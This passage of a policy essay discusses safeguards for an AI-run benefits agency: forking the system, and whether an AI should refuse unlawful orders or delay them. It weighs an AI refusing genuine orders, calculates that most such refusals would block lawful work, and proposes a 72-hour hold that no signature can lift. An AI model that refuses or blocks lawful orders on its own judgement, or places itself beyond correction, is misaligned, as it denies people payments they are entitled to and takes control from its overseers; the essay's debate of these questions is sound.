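Not everyone follows a fork. In 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Most users adopted new rules that returned the money. A minority thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger and kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic. Both versions still exist, and each has its own currency.

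Two versions of the benefits agency could not both spend the same budget. The courts and the audit office could copy the verifier and the payment list to another server in a day and give the copy new trust anchors, but it would pay nobody unless the government's bank accepted its payment files. After such a fork, the bank would have to choose between the two agencies, much as foreign banks did during Libya's dispute. Claimants have even less choice, because no rival agency offers disability payments.

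Being able to copy the system is still useful against suppliers, because a developer or host has less power over an agency that could replace it within days. For a copy to be useful against the cabinet, the agency's contract with the bank would have to state in advance whose signature makes the bank switch to it. That signatory would become part of the root of trust and should be included on the map.

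### The AI's own judgement

The AI might also refuse to obey a captured root. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to reject unlawful orders. Such an AI could read a genuine cabinet order, notice that the 30,000 people losing payments all live in opposition districts, and decline to carry it out, which no signature check can do. An attacker would then need to defeat the AI's judgement as well as get hold of a key.

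Hurwicz's lecture gives some support to the idea. It describes "intervenors", guardians whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough standing to restrain others. He thought that such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to make them judges. If training could reliably produce the same disposition in an AI, an agency could have an intervenor review every order at little cost.

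The objection is that this moves the final say to whoever trained the AI's judgement, or to the AI itself. Bendor and Swistak note that their model can include AI agents as members of an organisation. An AI that can refuse any order, and that nobody can overrule, is an unreviewed member. Bendor and Swistak also discuss an old way around their theorem, the belief that a king answers only to God. A perfect reviewer at the top would need no review, so the hierarchy would be consistent. But everyone in the kingdom can believe in such a reviewer without anyone knowing whether the belief is true. Treating an AI's legal judgement as beyond correction makes the same assumption, and it is harder to justify because people know that a company trained the AI and can retrain it.

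Even a well-meaning AI would often be wrong. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 orders a year, of which ten are unlawful. The AI refuses 95% of the unlawful ones and, by mistake, 1% of the lawful ones:

- Unlawful orders refused: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Lawful orders refused: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

About nine in ten refusals would block a lawful order. The rates are invented, but when unlawful orders are rare, even a small error rate makes most refusals false alarms.

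Copies of one AI also lack the independence that makes human refusal a serious obstacle. If an order needs twenty officials and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Twenty copies of the same model, given the same order, will probably all respond the same way, so the chance that any of them refuses stays near 10%. Wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest. Using models from several developers would restore some independence, for the same reason that Wheeler's test needs a compiler from somebody else.

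The hardest choice is what the AI should do when it refuses an order and a court tells it to proceed. If it obeys any valid court signature, it fails when an attacker holds the courts' keys, which is the case it is meant to guard against. If it still refuses, it puts itself above the courts. Training can't remove this dilemma, because the AI sees the same valid signature whether a real judge or an impostor signed the order.

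A delay is a reasonable compromise. The AI could hold a suspicious order once, for 72 hours, and send it, along with the reasons for suspicion, to the courts, the audit office and the public log. No signature could shorten the wait, so someone posing as a judge couldn't lift it, and the real judges would have three days to declare the order a forgery. The order would then go ahead unless a court or the audit office had stopped it. At the error rates above, the AI would delay about 100 lawful orders a year by three days.

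The power should cover only orders that stop or reduce payments people already depend on. The judge's order to restore the 30,000 disability payments would then go through at once, even if the AI or the company that trained it disagreed with the ruling.
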